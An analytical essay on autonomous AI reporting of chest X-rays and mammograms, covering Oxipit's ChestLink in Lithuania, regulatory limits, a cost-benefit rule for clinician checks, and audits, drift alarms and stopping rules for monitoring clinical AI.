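Autonomous reporting of chest X-rays is already in use in Lithuania, although all the details come from the manufacturer. The Lithuanian company Oxipit makes ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays that it classifies with high confidence as showing no abnormality. AuntMinnie's *Sectra to acquire AI radiology developer Oxipit* says the software removes these X-rays from the radiologist's list. According to Nash and colleagues, ChestLink was the first product to receive a CE mark for autonomous reporting of chest X-rays.

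Oxipit says that Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic, uses ChestLink on X-rays from health checks that people need for a job or licence. According to the company, the AI reports about 80% of these X-rays, and the examining physician can act on the result without waiting for a radiologist.

But the clinic's head of radiology still can't remove radiologists from the process entirely, because payment rules require them to sign off on every report. The AI's result therefore takes effect before the signature that is supposed to approve it. Oxipit does not describe what radiologists do before they sign. If they look carefully at each X-ray, the clinic saves patients' time but little of the radiologists' time, and if they sign without looking, the signature adds no protection.

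Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* states that the software can report 26% of all chest X-rays on its own at a second Lithuanian clinic, in Kaunas. The clinic may let it report a smaller share.

Autonomous reporting of X-rays is illegal in the UK because, as Nash and colleagues explain, the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign the report. The report must also cover what the result means for the patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and software that analyses only the image would not have the history needed to recommend one. Data protection law also lets patients opt out of significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so hospitals would need a separate route for those who did.

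The makers of such tools have to accept many false alarms to avoid missing disease. Oxipit (2022) reports a Finnish study of 10,000 chest X-rays from primary care, in which ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which tools set up for autonomous reporting had sensitivities above 99% and specificities of 28% to 67%.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays are abnormal. This 10% share is within the 1% to 20% range that *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives. With the Finnish figures, the AI would clear 3,276 of the 9,000 normal X-rays and wrongly clear 2 of the 1,000 abnormal ones. Radiologists would still read the other 6,722.

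A tool with a specificity of 36.4% cannot clear 80% of X-rays, even if every patient is healthy. The software must perform differently at Šeškinės Poliklinika. The clinic may use a newer version or a less cautious cut-off, or its patients may be younger and have X-rays that are easier to classify. These possibilities carry different risks. The case study does not report how many abnormalities the AI missed at the clinic, and the Finnish sensitivity figure may not apply to its patients.

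### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule can help decide which outputs clinicians should check. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* the detection rate, *L* the harm avoided by correcting an error, and *c* the cost of the check. A check is worth its cost if:

**p × d × L > c**

Suppose a check costs 15 euros, the clinician detects half of the errors, and each correction avoids harm valued at 20,000 euros. If the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the expected benefit of a check is 0.001 × 0.5 × 20,000 = 10 euros, which is less than its cost. At an error rate of 1%, the benefit is 100 euros, well above the cost. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 0.15%, or about one error in 670 outputs.

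*p* should be the error rate for the type of output in question, not for the tool as a whole. An AI that is wrong in 1% of all cases might be wrong in only 0.05% of those where it is most confident. *L* also varies between types of output. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue that clinicians should concentrate on findings where an error would be most serious. For example, a clinic could check every drug dose in its AI-drafted letters but only a sample of the directions to the car park. They did not test whether their proposed framework makes care safer.

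In PRAIM, radiologists found a cancer in one of every 5,800 tagged mammograms, which gives an estimate of *p* × *d* for the rule. If finding a cancer avoids harm worth 20,000 euros, reading a tagged mammogram has an expected benefit of about 3.40 euros. That would not justify a 15-euro check, but having two radiologists each spend well under a minute might cost closer to 2 euros, which would justify it.

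The rule also needs to include the harm that checks can do. Radiologists in PRAIM recalled 3,067 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, and 3,022 of them had no confirmed cancer. These recalls are similar to wrongful overrides. If *f* is again the rate of wrongful overrides among correct outputs, and *H* is the harm from each one (here, worry and extra tests), the full rule is:

**p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × H**

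In this case *f* is about 1.15%. If each needless recall does harm worth 300 euros, the average harm per tagged mammogram is about 3.50 euros, slightly more than the expected benefit of 3.40 euros, so the check would not be worth doing even if it were free. But if finding a cancer avoided harm worth 100,000 euros, the benefit would rise to about 17 euros, and a 2-euro check would clearly be worth doing. All these amounts are assumptions, but they show that the decision can depend as much on how a health service values a missed cancer and a false alarm as on how accurate the AI is.

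### Unusual patients, shared faults and harms without a price

The error rate is most uncertain for the patients who may most need a check. Suppose one patient in 100 has an unusual condition, and the AI is wrong for 2% of these patients and 0.08% of everyone else. The overall error rate is then about 0.1%, and the first example suggests that checks are not worth their cost. But for patients with the condition, the expected benefit of a check is 200 euros. Nash and colleagues note that some studies found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups, so this is also a question of fairness.

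A hospital can send patients with a known risk to a clinician, but it needs a lot of data to identify them. If experts confirm *n* outputs and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below the break-even point of 0.15%, a hospital needs 2,000 confirmed, error-free outputs. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, it would need outputs from about 200,000 patients.

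The rule also treats errors as separate events, although one software fault can cause many. Vara says radiologists use its software for more than 250,000 screenings a month. Suppose the AI cleared 60% of those without a radiologist, and a faulty update raised the number of missed cancers from 0.17 to 1 per 1,000 cleared mammograms. The AI would miss about 125 more cancers a month until someone noticed. A radiologist who developed a similar blind spot would affect far fewer women, and a colleague might catch the errors under double reading.

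Agyei examines several cases in which a single system affected many patients. In one, an algorithm used the cost of patients' care to estimate their health risks, which put Black patients at a disadvantage. Individual checks may not stop this kind of error, but they produce a record of how often clinicians disagree with the system, and a sudden increase can be an early sign that something is wrong. If a hospital stops checking, it loses this warning as well as the corrections to individual cases.

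Money is also a poor measure of some harms, such as losing the clinician involvement that patients generally want. The hospital saves 15 euros each time it skips a check, but a woman whose cancer is missed bears most of the harm. A health service could reasonably require a check that fails the rule, but it should state what the check is for and what else the clinician could do with the time.

### Replacing the individual check

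If clinicians no longer check every output, the hospital needs another way to detect when the AI is failing. It can have radiologists read a random sample of the cases the AI cleared, set alarms for changes in the AI's behaviour, and decide in advance when to stop using it. The hospital can also give the AI autonomy gradually. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose that an AI first only observe, then make recommendations that people review, and, once it has proved reliable, act directly only within narrow limits. In a screening programme, the AI could first record which mammograms it would have cleared while radiologists continued to read them all.

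Nash and colleagues recommend random audits because hospitals that use autonomous reporting can no longer check quality in the usual way, by looking for discrepancies between radiologists' reports. They doubt that hospitals can rely on staff to report errors, since staff seldom report problems with medical devices.

Audits detect large failures better than small ones. Suppose a programme audits 5% of the 6,000 mammograms that the AI cleared in the earlier example, which adds only 300 readings. If 1% of the cleared mammograms showed a cancer that radiologists could find, the audit would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But at the rate in PRAIM, one cancer in 5,800, only about one audit in 20 would find a cancer. The programme would need to audit tens of thousands of mammograms to notice that this rate had doubled.

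The auditors should also not know which mammograms the AI has cleared, since a "cleared" tag may lead them to read faster. A programme can keep this from them by mixing the audited mammograms into the radiologists' ordinary list. It should then check whether any women with cleared mammograms later develop cancer, although that can take two years.

An alarm can react much sooner. An AI system's performance can drift, or change over time, because of new equipment, different patients or new reporting standards. A site can look for signs of drift without knowing who has cancer. If the AI usually clears 60% of 1,000 mammograms a week, chance alone would move the figure between about 57% and 63% in most weeks. A jump to 70% after the site installed a new X-ray machine would be a reason to investigate. But an alarm based on this percentage would not go off if the AI started to clear the wrong mammograms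 while still clearing 60%.

Setting the alarm's sensitivity is difficult. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose performance varied between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A strict limit might have halted the tool during an ordinary dip, and a loose one might have missed a real decline. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists which measurements should trigger action as a question for future research. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found only one guideline on monitoring among its 39 sources, and that guideline gave little advice on what to measure or which statistical methods to use.

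A stopping rule should specify the limits, who can halt the AI, and what happens to the cases it has already cleared. Carrying it out also requires enough staff. In the earlier example, a programme that stopped autonomous reporting would have to go from 5,000 readings to 11,000, or to 20,000 if it returned to double reading. A programme that had used the AI to cut radiologists might not have the staff for this, and would then be under pressure to ignore the alarm.

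Many hospitals are not prepared for this kind of monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of the hospitals that monitored their AI did not check continuously for drift.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports that a review of clinical AI deployments in 12 studies found none with a formal system for continuing oversight by clinicians. Yesil does not name the review or its authors, and the original study cannot be identified, so the claim should carry little weight for now.

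Even if the count is right, it does not justify Yesil's broader statement that hospitals are deploying AI without any such systems. The 12 studies may have focused on how researchers developed the AI and left out what happened later. Even if up to about 22% of deployments had formal oversight, a sample that small could still include none of them. The claim is also compatible with the 58.1% figure, because technical staff or the manufacturer can monitor an AI system without clinicians taking part.
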